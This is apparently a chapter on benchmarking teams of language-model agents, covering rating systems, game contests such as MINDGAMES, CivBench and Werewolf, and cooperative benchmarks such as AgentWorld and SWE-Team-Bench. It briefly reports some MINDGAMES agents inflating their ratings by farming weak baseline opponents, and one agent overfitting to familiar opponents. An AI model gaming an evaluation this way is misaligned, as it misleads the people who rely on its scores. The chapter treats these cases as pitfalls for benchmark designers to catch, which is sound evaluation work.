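The defence game that Ullah and colleagues built is the most informative recent contest between teams of language models, because readers can see from the logs why each team scored as it did. They compared three ways of organising four defenders, all running on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. In the first, a commander gave every defender its task. In the second, each defender independently took the task it rated highest. In the third, the defenders bid for tasks, and an auction program gave each task to a single bidder. Each team played 240 episodes. Intruders got through in 32% of them against the commander's team, 29% against the independent defenders and 15% against the auction team.

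With perfect communication, two or more independent defenders were doing the same task in 68% of the program's once-per-second checks. With the auction, this never happened in 2,035 checks. The commander also avoided duplication, but only 16 of the 39,077 tasks it assigned were searches for intruders. As a result, intruders went unseen for 59% of their time in play, compared with 41% against the auction team. Limiting radio range raised the commander's failure rate by 18 percentage points but hardly changed the auction team's.

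The auction is ordinary software that runs outside the language models, so the result is better evidence for giving agents a rule that settles conflicts than for their ability to coordinate by themselves. When Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite could rewrite the formula behind its bids, the auction team's failure rate rose from 15% to 53%. With the same freedom, GPT-6.1 Sol let intruders through in 7 of 30 episodes with four intruders and perfect communication, compared with 23 of 30 for the cheaper Gemini model.

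Hawili and colleagues tested a team of five language-model agents, all copies of Qwen3.5-9B, against nine trained or scripted teams. The agents drew 13 games and lost 77. Almost all of their moves were legal, but they made only five kills in the 90 games. Two or more of them attacked in the same turn about once per game, compared with 46 times for their opponents, and they stood more than twice as far apart as their opponents did. The model was small, had no memory of earlier turns and ran with its reasoning mode switched off, so stronger models might well do better.

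The largest of these contests is the Werewolf game in Game Arena, where Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues ran 31,472 eight-player games with ten models. They rated models separately in each role, because a werewolf and a villager don't have equal chances of winning. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash helped their side in every role. Claude Sonnet 4.5 hurt its side when it played the seer, perhaps because it had trouble sharing what it knew without attracting suspicion.

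### When response speed decides the match

In a real-time contest, a team may lose because its agents spend the match waiting for their next program. Schipper and colleagues estimate the wait from the logs:

idle time = average response time × (programs written per episode − 1)

The first program adds no waiting time because the agent writes it before the clock starts. With o3-mini, a response took 25.45 seconds and an agent wrote 1.37 programs per episode on average, so it waited 25.45 × 0.37 ≈ 9.4 seconds per episode. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, a response took 5.36 seconds and an agent wrote 1.51 programs, so it waited about 2.7 seconds.

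The difference is less than 6% of a two-minute episode, yet o3-mini scored 35% fewer points. The formula may leave out some of the waiting time, since an agent must also review its last attempt before rewriting the program. Even so, slowness probably explains only part of the gap. The high sabotage score suggests that the o3-mini team spent much of its time on the opponents' crops instead of its own.

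A designer can check whether one team scores during long gaps between an opposing agent's actions. The designer can then replay the same match-up with the clock paused during model calls to see whether the faster team still wins.

### When a team learns its opponents by heart

After TactiCrafter had played one script five times, Schipper and colleagues had it play a sixth episode against either the same script or a different one. It led by an average of 1.53 points against the familiar script and trailed by 2.84 against the others. In Dash & Dine, its win rate was 60% against the familiar script and 44% against the others. In Mushroom War, where the opponents' strategy matters less, its win rate was 33% in both cases. TactiCrafter still did better against an unfamiliar script than it had in its first episode, so some of the learning carried over.

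Self-play carries a similar risk, as it did in Hanabi. TactiCrafter played itself for 20 episodes in each game and was regularly tested against the scripts. In Mushroom War, it went from trailing by an average of 8 points to trailing by an average of 1.8 after 15 episodes. In Dash & Dine, it went from leading by an average of 3 points to trailing by an average of 5.2 after 20. Schipper and colleagues suggest deleting the notes about the opponent before a new match and keeping those about how the game works.

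A team that has memorised its opponents makes the same counter-moves from the opening seconds, before it has seen what the other side is doing. For example, it may destroy berry bushes when nobody is picking berries. The logs can also show when a lopsided result is due to something other than tactics. In one self-play episode, the red team won by 26 points partly because a blue agent looked for berries in its own inventory instead of in the field and concluded that there were none.

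The usual precaution is to keep some opponents and maps back for the final test. Hawili and colleagues reserve ten of their 52 maps and add eight puzzles in which a team must win from a nearly lost position. Their nine ranked teams won only 23 of 18,432 puzzle games, and none did significantly better in any puzzle than a player choosing random moves. Ranking high among known opponents did not mean that a team could solve an unfamiliar position.

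### When one agent does all the work

A team can win without much teamwork if one member is good enough. Hawili and colleagues had the game's lead developer, an expert player, control one character alongside four trained agents. The mixed team won two of its three games, by margins in the normal range for a team of only trained agents. But on a scale from 1 to 7, the developer rated the fluency of the teamwork 1 and their own share of the work 7. Three games and one person's ratings are limited evidence, but the win record did not reflect the poor teamwork the developer reported.

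To find such cases, a designer has to log which agent did what, and to whom. Points per agent are not enough, because in Mushroom War an agent that only clears slime scores nothing, yet without it the mushrooms might never grow back. The designer should count the slime blocks each agent removes as well as the mushrooms it collects, and then replace one agent with an idle one. If the team's lead hardly changes, the replaced agent was contributing little, even if it was very active.

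## Rating teams from match results

The simplest summary of match results is each team's win rate, but a team can raise its win rate by playing weak opponents. Rating systems try to correct for this by giving more credit for beating a strong opponent than for beating a weak one.

### Elo ratings

Arpad Elo developed the best-known system for chess in 1959. It turns the gap between two ratings, R_A and R_B, into an expected score for team A:

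E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, or an expected score of 91%. After the match, A's rating moves towards the actual result:

new R_A = R_A + K × (S_A − E_A)

S_A is 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss. K sets the size of the step and is usually 16 or 32.

Suppose A has 1600 points, B has 1500 and K is 32. A's expected score is 1/(1 + 10^(−0.25)) ≈ 0.64. If A wins, it gains 32 × 0.36 ≈ 11.5 points and B loses the same number. If A loses, it drops 32 × 0.64 ≈ 20.5 points.

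Each update starts from the previous one, so the same results in a different order give slightly different ratings, as *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (2026) notes of its own tournament. Recent matches also count for more, which suits players who improve over time. If the agents don't change, it is better to fit all the results at once with the Bradley–Terry model, which uses the same formula and finds the ratings that make the observed results most likely. *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogame* (2026) does this for board games with several players by splitting each finishing order into pairs, so a player who comes second out of three has one win and one loss.

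### TrueSkill and the sum of a team's members

Elo doesn't show whether a rating rests on 3 matches or 300, and it can't rate the individual members of a team. *TrueSkill*, by Herbrich, Minka and Graepel, describes a system that does both, which Microsoft built for its Xbox Live gaming service.

TrueSkill stores two numbers per player, a mean skill μ and an uncertainty σ. A new player starts with μ = 25 and σ = 25/3 ≈ 8.3. The model assumes that a player's performance in a match is their skill plus random noise with a standard deviation of β = 25/6 ≈ 4.2. A team's performance is the sum of its members' performances, and the higher sum wins. If draws are impossible, each member of the winning team gets this update:

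new μ = μ + (σ²/c) × v(t)

new σ² = σ² × [1 − (σ²/c²) × v(t) × (v(t) + t)]

Here c² is the sum of β² + σ² over everyone in the match, and t is the winners' total μ minus the losers' total μ, divided by c. The function v(t) is the density of the standard normal curve at t divided by the area under the curve to the left of t. v(t) is large when the result is surprising. Each loser's μ falls by the same rule.

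If two new players meet, c ≈ 13.2, t = 0 and v ≈ 0.80. The winner gains 69.4/13.2 × 0.80 ≈ 4.2 points, and both players' σ falls to 7.2. If four new players play in two teams of two, each winner gains 3.0 points and σ falls only to 7.8, because we can't tell from the result which teammate was responsible.

Xbox Live displayed μ − 3σ, where μ is a player's estimated skill and σ is the uncertainty in that estimate, so a new player started at 0 and could climb only by playing well in enough matches to make the estimate more certain.

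TrueSkill's assumption that a team's skill is the sum of its members' skills can be badly wrong. Suppose two agents rated 30 play two agents rated 25, and the uncertainty in all four ratings is negligible. TrueSkill gives the higher-rated pair an 88% chance of winning. But if both agents in that pair are harvesters and neither will clear slime in Mushroom War, they may lose most of their matches. TrueSkill then lowers both their ratings, even though either agent might do very well with a partner who clears slime.

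Herbrich and colleagues compared TrueSkill with Elo on data from the shooting game Halo 2. TrueSkill predicted results slightly better in three formats but slightly worse in four-against-four matches, where it was also worse at identifying evenly matched games. The researchers suggest that a team's performance may not be the sum of its players' performances in that format, because most of those matches were capture the flag.

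*Evaluating Team Skill Aggregation in Online Competitive Games* (Dehpanah, Ghori and colleagues, 2021) tested replacing the sum of members' ratings with the rating of the best or weakest member, on over 100,000 matches between humans. Using the best member's rating usually gave better predictions. In League of Legends, a five-against-five game, it raised Elo's accuracy from 61% to 76% for the top players. Across all players, it raised accuracy only from 49% to 50%, which is no better than chance.

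Rating each line-up as if it were a single player is safer for a benchmark. This needs more matches, since ten agents can form 45 different pairs, but it also lets the designer compare a pair's results with its members' separate ratings. If the pair does much worse than those ratings predict, its members probably work badly together.

### When teams beat each other in a cycle

Suppose team A always beats B, B always beats C, and C always beats A. If each pair plays equally often, each team wins half its matches and all three end up with the same Elo rating. Elo then gives each team a 50% chance of winning every match, although every result is certain. More matches won't fix this, because no set of three numbers can put A above B, B above C and C above A.

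In *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) found a milder cycle among three programs that play the board game Go. The programs were Zen and two versions of AlphaGo, one using a network that judges positions (the value version) and one using a network that suggests moves (the policy version).

| Match | Actual win rate of the first program | Elo's prediction |
|---|---|---|
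| AlphaGo value version against policy version | 70% | 41% |
| AlphaGo policy version against Zen | 100% | 67% |
| Zen against AlphaGo value version | 60% | 42% |

Elo ratings gave the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. *Who is a Better Player* (2025) also found cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, among language models playing board games against each other. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) lists Dota 2 and StarCraft II among the video games where cycles occur.

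### What to report besides a rating

The most direct remedy is to publish the full win matrix, a table of every team's win rate against every other team. If there are only a few teams, readers can see a cycle in it immediately. With 20 teams there are 190 pairings, and each needs enough matches to estimate its win rate.

Balduzzi and colleagues propose Nash averaging, which rates teams in a way that accounts for cycles. The method finds a mixture of teams, meaning a set of probabilities for choosing each team at random, that no team beats on average. It then rates every team by its average result against that mixture. If several mixtures qualify, it uses the most even one.

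Balduzzi and colleagues measure results in log-odds, which are infinite for a 100% win rate, so this example uses ordinary win rates. For the three Go programs, the mixture is 62.5% value version, 12.5% policy version and 25% Zen. The policy version wins 0.625 × 30% + 0.125 × 50% + 0.25 × 100% = 50% against this mixture. The other two also win 50%, so all three are equally good by this measure. If a fourth program joined and lost to all of them, it would get no weight in the mixture, and beating it would add nothing to a program's score.

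Nash averaging also keeps duplicate entries from distorting the ratings. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 99% of the time. If C is entered twice, a plain average of win rates puts B at the top and A at the bottom, because B usually beats both copies of C and A usually loses to them. Nash averaging splits C's weight between the two copies and still rates all the teams equally.

This method has drawbacks. If one team beats all the others, it gets all the weight, and every other team's rating depends only on its results against that team. A small change in the results can also change the weights suddenly. The method applies only to two-sided zero-sum games. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) presents a more general method that removes this restriction and also ignores copies.

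All of these measures depend on which teams entered. *Alpha-Kitten* (2026) ranked 20 trained card-playing agents by their results against each other, and again by their results against two language models. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.12, so an agent's rank among the 20 barely helped predict how it would do against the language models.

Exploitability asks instead how badly a team could lose to an opponent who has worked out its strategy:

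exploitability = (average payoff of the best counter-strategy) − (the value of the game for the side playing it)

In Colonel Blotto, each side secretly divides 20 troops among three fields, and the side with more troops on at least two fields wins the round. A team that always plays 7, 7 and 6 loses every round to 8, 8 and 4. The game is symmetric, so its value is 0, and if a win scores 1 and a loss −1, the team's exploitability is 1, the maximum. The same team could still have a high rating if none of its opponents noticed the pattern.

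Finding the best counter-strategy is usually impossible in a large game. A designer can instead freeze the team, train or prompt an opponent to beat it, and report how much that opponent wins. This figure is a lower bound on how much the best counter-strategy would win. A high figure proves that the team has a weakness, but a low one may only mean that the opponent failed to find one.

### MINDGAMES

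*MINDGAMES* (2026) describes a competition at NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference. Seventy-six groups of developers entered 944 language-model agents, which played four text games.

| Game | Players | How to win | Final-stage games with an invalid move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonel Blotto | 2 | Win the most rounds | 8.5% |
| Iterated prisoner's dilemma | 3 | Have the highest total after several rounds of cooperating or betraying | 0% |
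| Codenames | 2 teams of 2 | Guess the team's secret words first, from a teammate's one-word clues | 38.6% |
| Secret Mafia | 6 | As mafia, match the villagers' number; as villagers, vote out the mafia | 50.3% |

The organisers rated agents with TrueSkill, starting each at a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 25/3. During an open stage in summer 2025, some agents inflated their ratings by repeatedly beating weak baseline agents that were always online. For the final stage, the organisers reset the ratings, matched entrants mainly with each other, and required at least 30 games per agent in each of the first three games and 50 in Secret Mafia.

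In2AI won the combined ranking for the first three games in both the division for small open models and the unlimited division. Its agent was a small model, Qwen3-8B, which the group had trained on these games by reinforcement learning. It finished ahead of agents that prompted GPT-5. In Secret Mafia, RLGaming won the small-model division and Phoebus won the unlimited one.

The logs give reason to doubt some of these rankings. RLGaming's winning Mafia agent made an invalid move in only 4 of its 130 games, but at least one opponent made one in 129 of them. Many of these errors probably came from a single entrant, which made errors in 111 of its 132 games. The small-model division had only seven agents for six seats, so that entrant was in nearly every game. The ranking therefore partly measured how well agents coped with other players' errors, which is separate from skill at lying or spotting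 lies.

Even in Colonel Blotto, where errors were rarer, an agent called Corleone had a misleading score. It won 39.9% of its 183 games, or about 73. Its opponent forfeited 71 games after invalid moves, so Corleone won only about 2 of the other 112. The prisoner's dilemma appears to have no errors only because the program replaces every invalid move with "cooperate".

As a rule of thumb, the organisers suggest that the ranking mostly shows who survives other players' failures if more than about 30% of games contain an error and games that break down typically do so before half the normal length. Publishing forfeits separately and calculating a second win rate from error-free games therefore helps.

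The Codenames table shows why uncertainty matters. In the unlimited division, the agent with the highest mean rating, 31.4 ± 6.7, had played one game. An agent from RLGaming had a rating of 30.4 ± 1.4 after 75 games. Subtracting three times the uncertainty from each mean gives 11.3 for the first agent and 26.2 for the second. Near-copies were also common. In Colonel Blotto, seven of the ten highest-rated unlimited agents were versions of In2AI's agent.

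### CivBench and games that take hundreds of turns

Some games are too long for wins to provide much information. In the strategy game Civilization V, eight players build rival empires over hundreds of turns, and one wins. The result doesn't distinguish a player who nearly won from one who was far behind throughout.

*CivBench* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) estimates how well each player was doing throughout the game. It uses a model trained on past games to predict each player's chance of winning from 23 features of the current position, such as technology, cities and military strength. It then averages each player's predicted chances over the game, giving later turns more weight. For example, if a player's chances are 10%, 20% and 60% at one third, two thirds and the end of the game, the weighted average is (⅓ × 10 + ⅔ × 20 + 1 × 60)/2 ≈ 38%, compared with a plain average of 30%.

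Next, they compare each player with the strongest player in the same game and adjust for the advantages of different civilisations. They correct the standings when the winner wasn't the strongest player on average, which happened in 26.5% of games. A Bradley–Terry model turns the standings into ratings, with the game's built-in AI fixed at 1500.

Seven language models played 307 games, setting the strategy while the built-in AI moved the units. Four set-ups did not differ significantly in rating from the built-in AI's own strategy, and the highest-rated, Kimi-K2.5 with summaries from an assistant model, reached 1503. A control that chose technologies and policies at random was rated 1339. The summaries raised Kimi-K2.5's rating by 67 points but lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 99, so the ratings apply to a model together with its set-up.

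This approach gets much more information out of each game, but the accuracy of the ratings depends on the predictions. The final predictor did better than the game's own score, which worked well only for military victories, and alternative predictors ranked the players similarly. But the final predictor made little use of information about current wars, and all the predictors could misjudge unusual strategies in the same way. Ratings took between 20 and 60 games to settle. For example, Qwen-3.5 without summaries started at around 1550 after a few good games and later fell to about 1425.

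Andrews, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026) used the same name, *CivBench*, for a different benchmark, which tested single agents in Civilization VI. Its 23 games produced only three wins, too few to rank the models, so the study measured the agents' habits instead. Agents had instructions to check every 20 turns whether anyone was close to winning, but they did so only every 30 to 75 turns. They also carried out only about half to two thirds of the plans they had written down for the next ten turns.

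### How many matches are enough

Suppose a team wins 55% of its matches in the long run, and a designer wants to show that it is better than its opponent. If the teams were equal, the win rate over n independent matches would vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 0.5/√n. It would stay within 1.96 × 0.5/√n = 0.98/√n of 50% in 95% of such series. Setting this margin to 5 percentage points gives:

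n = (0.98/0.05)² ≈ 385 matches

This is not really enough. A team with a true win rate of 55% will score below 55% about half the time, so 385 matches would detect its advantage only about half the time. For an 80% chance of detecting it, the designer needs:

n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) / 0.05]² ≈ 783 matches

| True win rate | Lead in Elo points | Matches for a 50% chance of detection | Matches for an 80% chance |
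|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 14 | 2,401 | 4,904 |
| 55% | 35 | 385 | 783 |
| 60% | 70 | 97 | 194 |
| 70% | 147 | 25 | 47 |

Many benchmarks play far fewer matches. MINDGAMES recommends testing a new agent on 30 games of Colonel Blotto, which gives a win rate with a margin of error of plus or minus 18 percentage points. Comparing two teams' win rates against the same opponents takes even more matches, because both rates are uncertain. Schipper and colleagues would have needed about 2,400 episodes per system to confirm TactiCrafter's lead of four percentage points in win rate over the single-prompt team.

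These figures assume independent matches. Replaying the same map with two deterministic scripts adds no information, and when agents keep notes, one match affects the next. A game with eight players gives 28 pairwise results, but one player's lucky start can affect seven of them. *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogame* accounts for this by resampling whole matches when estimating uncertainty.

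When two teams play a long series, the designer also has to decide whether to rank them by games won or by series won. If only the series counts, a result of 251 to 249 is worth as much as 400 to 100, so a few lucky games can change the ranking. In a tournament of 50 agents with 500 games per pair, *Alpha-Kitten* found that the two methods placed 23 agents at least two ranks apart.

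## Building and scoring a shared-goal task

In a contest, much of the difficulty comes from the other team. A shared-goal task has no opponent, so its designer has to create the difficulty and make sure it requires teamwork. Otherwise one capable agent can do all the work while its teammates do nothing.

A task can be long and difficult without requiring teamwork. *MAC-Bench* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 50 tasks from each of three benchmarks that developers commonly use to test teams of agents. In GAIA, a set of questions for AI assistants, and SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, 98% of the tasks were a single job or a series of steps that mostly followed one another. In Terminal-Bench 2.0, where agents work from a command line, only 22% clearly had several parts that depended on each other.

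### Splitting the task

A designer can make agents depend on each other by giving them different knowledge, abilities, locations or permissions.

Information is the easiest thing to divide among agents. When Sun and colleagues measured the collaboration tax, they split the information so that neither half was enough to find the answer. They also chose problems that people can describe in several ways. For instance, two agents with halves of the same map may count rows from opposite corners, and they have to notice this before they can combine what they know.

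The prompt also affects how hard such a task is. In *MASBench* (2026), the prompt tells each agent that its information is incomplete by design and that an answer based on it alone is likely to be wrong. This warning is fair, but it makes the task easier by telling agents that something is missing, which people who work together often don't know. Sun and colleagues recovered a substantial part of the lost score just by adding four instructions to the prompt, one for each common mistake.

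Skills and places are easy to divide in a game. If only one agent can smelt iron and the mine is far from the forge, the others have to bring it ore. In an office, it is natural to divide permissions, so that one person writes a change and another approves it. Deadlines can make any of these splits harder. In *Multi-agent Framework for Time-Sensitive Complementary Collaboration in Minecraft*, Juheon, Wang and colleagues built tasks in which agents with different abilities have to work together in real time, so late help may be useless.

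Three checks are worth running before using the task. One agent with only its own share should fail. One agent with every share should usually succeed; otherwise, the team may fail for reasons unrelated to teamwork. The team should also fail if any one agent stops acting; otherwise, it didn't need that agent.

The designer should also work out what score random guessing would get. In one of MultiAgentBench's cooperative tasks, five agents investigate a slow database. The team may name two of five possible causes, only one of which is correct, so random guessing would be right 40% of the time. The five models that Zhu and colleagues tested scored between 28.5 and 53 out of 100, and two of them did worse than chance.

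### From mine to forge in AgentWorld

In *AgentWorld*, Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divide skills, equipment and starting places among the agents. Their benchmark runs in an online role-playing game and has 100 tasks written by people and 100 variants written by Claude Opus 4.5. Teams have 3 to 20 agents, and 45 of the 100 original tasks use teams of three.

In each round, the agents act one after another. Each agent reads a description of its surroundings and picks one of 13 tools, such as harvesting, crafting, handing over items or chatting. The tools handle details such as walking to the target, so that clumsy movement doesn't hide good teamwork. Agents can't see each other's observations or past actions, and they can communicate only by chat. Sending a message uses up the agent's action for that round.

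The Forge Vanguard task has ten agents. Miners dig up ore and coal and hand them to the smelter, who turns them into iron bars. The bars go to the smiths, who forge heavy swords and an axe. The smelter can't start until both ore and coal arrive, and the smiths can't start until the smelter has finished some bars.

Small errors in messages can break a chain like this. In one run of an AgentWorld task, an agent said it had handed over 12 gold ore, but the game listed the items as gold nuggets, and the smith needed ore. In another, an agent asked the wizard whether it had the sticks after the wizard had already used them to make a staff. Shu and colleagues found 61 communication errors in the messages of the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, and 23 of them were out-of-date or repeated messages like the question about the sticks.

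Each task has a round limit between 25 and 55. The task writers estimated the limit, ran pilot tests with two language models, and adjusted it to the number of rounds that successful runs needed. They also sorted the failed pilots into software faults, flaws in the task and mistakes by the agents, and revised the task until only the agents' mistakes remained. Some tasks can be finished in far fewer rounds than the limit allows. When Shu and colleagues cut the limit from 50 rounds to 10 on a subset of 35 tasks, Gemini 3 Flash completed 37.1% of them, down from 54.3%.

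The splits matter, but in a separate test, a single agent with all the roles and items still completed 28.6% of the tasks. Those tasks need several agents only because the designers divided the required roles and items among them.

### What counts as success

When a run ends, a program written for the task checks the state of the game. The run succeeds only if it meets every condition. Shu and colleagues also report partial success, which is the share of conditions met. A team that needs five logs and three kills but has only the logs fails the task, with a partial success of one half.

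The program that checks for success defines the goal in practice, so the designer should read it as carefully as the task description. In one AgentWorld task, a lumberjack, a woodworker and a wizard have to get the wizard a magic staff. The program checks only whether anyone has a staff, so the team would succeed even if the woodworker made the staff and kept it.

### Milestones and judged coordination

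A success rate gives no indication of how the agents divided the work. Zhu and colleagues try to capture this by breaking each task into milestones. A language model watches the run and records which milestones the team reaches and which agents contributed to each. The milestone indicator is:

KPI = (n₁ + n₂ + … + n_N) / (N × M)

The indicator is (n_1 + n_2 + ... + n_N) / (N × M), where N is the number of agents, M is the number of milestones, and n_j is the number of milestones to which agent j contributed. If there are four milestones and three agents contribute to three, two and one of them respectively, the indicator is (3 + 2 + 1) / (3 × 4) = 0.5.

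This formula penalises dividing up the work. If the same team reaches all four milestones and one agent handles each, the total is 4 and the indicator is 4/12 ≈ 0.33. The team would score 1 only if every agent contributed to every milestone, which is often a waste of effort. Zhu and colleagues found that the indicator fell as they increased the team from one agent to seven, and they attribute this to the difficulty of collaborating in larger groups. But the indicator would also fall if the larger teams divided the work well, so the result is weak evidence for their explanation.

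The language model that judges coordination reads the agents' messages and rates their communication from 1 to 5, or 0 if they sent none. It then rates their planning from 1 to 5. The coordination score is the average of the two ratings, multiplied by 20.

In the Minecraft task, a team has to build a structure from an exact description. A nearby chest holds all the blocks the team needs. The task score depends on the share of blocks that have the right type, position and orientation.

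| Model | Coordination score | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75.0 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69.0 | 9.15 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 63.6 | 5.05 |
| GPT-4o mini | 61.5 | 33.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.4 | 6.12 |

Zhu and colleagues traced Llama 3.1 70B's near-zero task score to its game commands, fewer than half of which ran. About 80% of the commands from the other two Llama models ran, as did nearly all of those from the GPT models. The Llama 3.1 70B agents may have planned and communicated well, but the judge rated how they talked about the work, which had little to do with whether they could carry it out. A judged score can help explain a failure, but it can't replace a check of the result. It's also a poor basis for choosing a team, since the best builders ranked fourth out of five for coordination.

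Zhu and colleagues compared the judge with people only in the game Werewolf. The average ratings were mostly close, although people gave GPT-4o mini's communication 3.61 and the judge gave it 3.00. The people had the same instructions and material as the judge, so their agreement shows that the judge rates the text much as a person would, but not that the ratings measure useful coordination. All five models date from 2024, and current ones issue far fewer faulty commands, so such an extreme mismatch is probably less likely now.

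A designer can score a team without a judge by building joint tasks into the game and counting how many the team completes. *Benchmarking Language Agents on Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Game Worlds* describes a survival game with coordination tasks of adjustable difficulty. On the hard setting, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 17.5% for coordination, almost matching the 17.6% scored by agents trained on the game for a billion steps. But the 13 language models tested earned only about 6% of the maximum reward on average.

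### Tracing which actions helped

Shu and colleagues give the language model a narrower job. Instead of rating the teamwork, it decides for each action whether that action helped the team to succeed. The resulting score is causal collaboration effectiveness:

CCE = (actions that contributed to success) / (all actions)

Their example is the magic staff task. One log makes four sticks, and a staff takes five sticks and a bead. The wizard starts with a bead, so the team needs at least two logs. Once the run is over, the judge, GPT-4.1, first picks the action that achieved the goal, which is crafting the staff. It then works backwards one round at a time and marks every action that helped a later marked action, such as making the sticks, handing over the logs and cutting them. The three agents took 27 actions in this run, and the judge marked 12:

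CCE = 12/27 ≈ 0.44

The other 15 actions didn't help. If the team had failed, its CCE would have been 0, whatever the agents had done.

Teams that divide the work very differently can have the same CCE. Suppose each of the three agents took nine actions. The 12 useful ones could be four from each agent, or nine from one, three from another and none from the last. CCE is 0.44 either way. Shu and colleagues therefore also score each agent by the share of its own actions that contributed. The agents in the first team would each score 0.44, and those in the second would score 1, 0.33 and 0.

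Judging single actions seems more reliable than judging teamwork as a whole, but it isn't exact. A person who labelled 84 actions agreed with the GPT-4.1 judge on 69 (82%). Replacing the judge with Claude Sonnet 4 or Llama 4 Maverick left the four tested models in the same order, but Claude Sonnet 4 lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's score from 0.294 to 0.241. The judge is told to count any action that was even somewhat helpful, so the true share of useful actions is probably lower than the score.

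### AgentWorld's results

Shu and colleagues ran teams of four models on the 100 original tasks. Every agent in a team used the same model.

| Model | Tasks completed | Partial success | CCE, all tasks | CCE, completed tasks | Messages per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52% | 71.5% | 0.320 | 0.609 | 11.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45% | 62.7% | 0.294 | 0.653 | 26.6 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 36% | 62.6% | 0.206 | 0.571 | 44.1 |
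| DeepSeek R1-70B | 20% | 43.5% | 0.125 | about 0.63 | 7.5 |

The figure of 0.63 for DeepSeek is its overall CCE divided by its success rate.

In the tasks that Gemini 3 Flash, the best model, completed, about 61% of its actions contributed to success. Its overall CCE is only 0.320 because the average includes a zero for each of the 48 tasks it failed, so Shu and colleagues' conclusion that less than a third of its actions contributed is misleading. The overall CCE is roughly the success rate multiplied by the efficiency of the successful runs, and the four models differ much more in success than in efficiency. A benchmark should report success rate and efficiency separately. Otherwise, a team that often fails looks wasteful even if it works as efficiently as the others when it succeeds.

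Sending more messages wasn't associated with better results. GPT-5 Mini sent four times as many messages as Gemini 3 Flash, and 26% of its actions in failed tasks were chat. DeepSeek sent the fewest and sent its first in round five on average, while the other models started in round one or two. This comparison can't establish how much communication is best because it covers only four models, which differ in many other ways.

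All four are small or older models, and stronger ones would probably do better. But all four failed on the same 27% of the tasks, and tasks that needed close timing between agents were among the hardest.

### MAC-Bench: connected work without fixed roles

AgentWorld's designers decide who does what, but in MAC-Bench a team receives a large job and has to organise itself. A single agent may also attempt the job. Chen and colleagues broke 100 existing tasks into smaller jobs and noted where one job needed another's result or two jobs changed the same record. They recombined these patterns into 48 new tasks in business and software, each with 3 to 10 substantial parts.

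In one task, the team has to find homes for 48 households. Each needs a suitable flat, a settled account, an appointment to collect the keys and matching handover records. Giving a household a different flat can change its fee, where it collects the keys and which officer it meets, so agents that handle these parts separately have to keep each other informed.

The progress score is the average share of goals reached, and the resolved rate is the share of tasks completed in full. If an agent changes a household's flat without updating the handover records, the team reaches three of the four goals, so it gets 75% for progress but hasn't resolved the task. A team can also score 100% for progress and still fail the task if it reaches every goal but damages something it should have left alone.

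Chen and colleagues tested their scoring program more thoroughly than most designers do. On every task, a reference solution passed and the untouched starting files failed. The team then planted errors in the solutions to 12 tasks. The program rejected all 36 faulty versions and accepted all 12 valid alternatives and all 12 repaired versions. Any designer could use this procedure to catch scoring programs that are too lenient or accept only one way of doing the job.

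The experiment compared a single agent with four team systems, using GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek-Flash with their reasoning modes switched off. No system resolved more than 3 of the 48 tasks (6.25%). Meta-Team made the most progress, at 22.6% with GPT-6 Luna and 23.9% with DeepSeek-Flash, compared with 17.7% and 21.9% for the single agent. The other three team systems scored between 5.4% and 9.7%. Meta-Team's 2-point lead with DeepSeek-Flash has a 95% interval from −6 to 10, so it could easily be due to chance.

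Many of the errors arose between agents whose own work looked fine. In a task about a market, one team's allocations and inspections were each consistent on their own, but 39 of the 48 inspections didn't match the allocations. In another task, different Meta-Team agents handled training bookings and calendars, and the dates still didn't match for 6 of 20 volunteers after an attempt to correct them. The token budget also kept scores down. In one set of runs, each system hit its limit in at least 34 of the 48 tasks, so some teams might have resolved more tasks with a larger budget.

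### SWE-Team-Bench: dividing the authority to act

*SWE-Team-Bench* (Wang, Yuan and Jiang, 2026) turns 246 real software issues into 250 team tasks. Each of the four or five agents works for a different person and can read only that person's private notes and records. Only the implementer can edit the code. A reviewer checks the change, a code owner approves a named list of files, and a testing owner records the tests and submits the result. In 150 of the tasks, a fifth agent responsible for quality, security or release must also sign off. The software blocks any action outside an agent's role, so no agent can complete the whole process alone.

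Wang and colleagues score the result and the process separately. Task success means the change passes the original project's tests. Workflow success means the right agents consulted their records, gave their approvals and submitted the change. Constraint success means the team changed all the required files, left forbidden ones alone and had approval for the change.

| Model | Task success | Workflow success | Constraint success |
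|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 35.2% | 78.4% | 98.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20.8% | 47.2% | 90.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 13.6% | 53.2% | 86.4% |

Completing the workflow did little to ensure a correct change. GPT-6.1 Sol teams fixed the issue in 72 of the 196 runs where they completed the workflow (37%) and in 16 of the 54 runs where they didn't (30%). One reason is that the implementer can earn the task score alone by writing a correct change, even if the team submits nothing. The task score therefore mostly measures one agent's coding, and the workflow score is the better measure of teamwork.

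The task scores also understate the agents' performance. Agents worked on shortened copies of the code, and each copied source file began with a two-line comment that the real project doesn't contain. If an agent's change included part of that comment, the testing program couldn't apply the change. This affected 47 of GPT-6.1 Sol's changes and 112 of Claude Opus 5.5's. Some of these would have failed anyway, but the comment may account for much of the gap between the two models.

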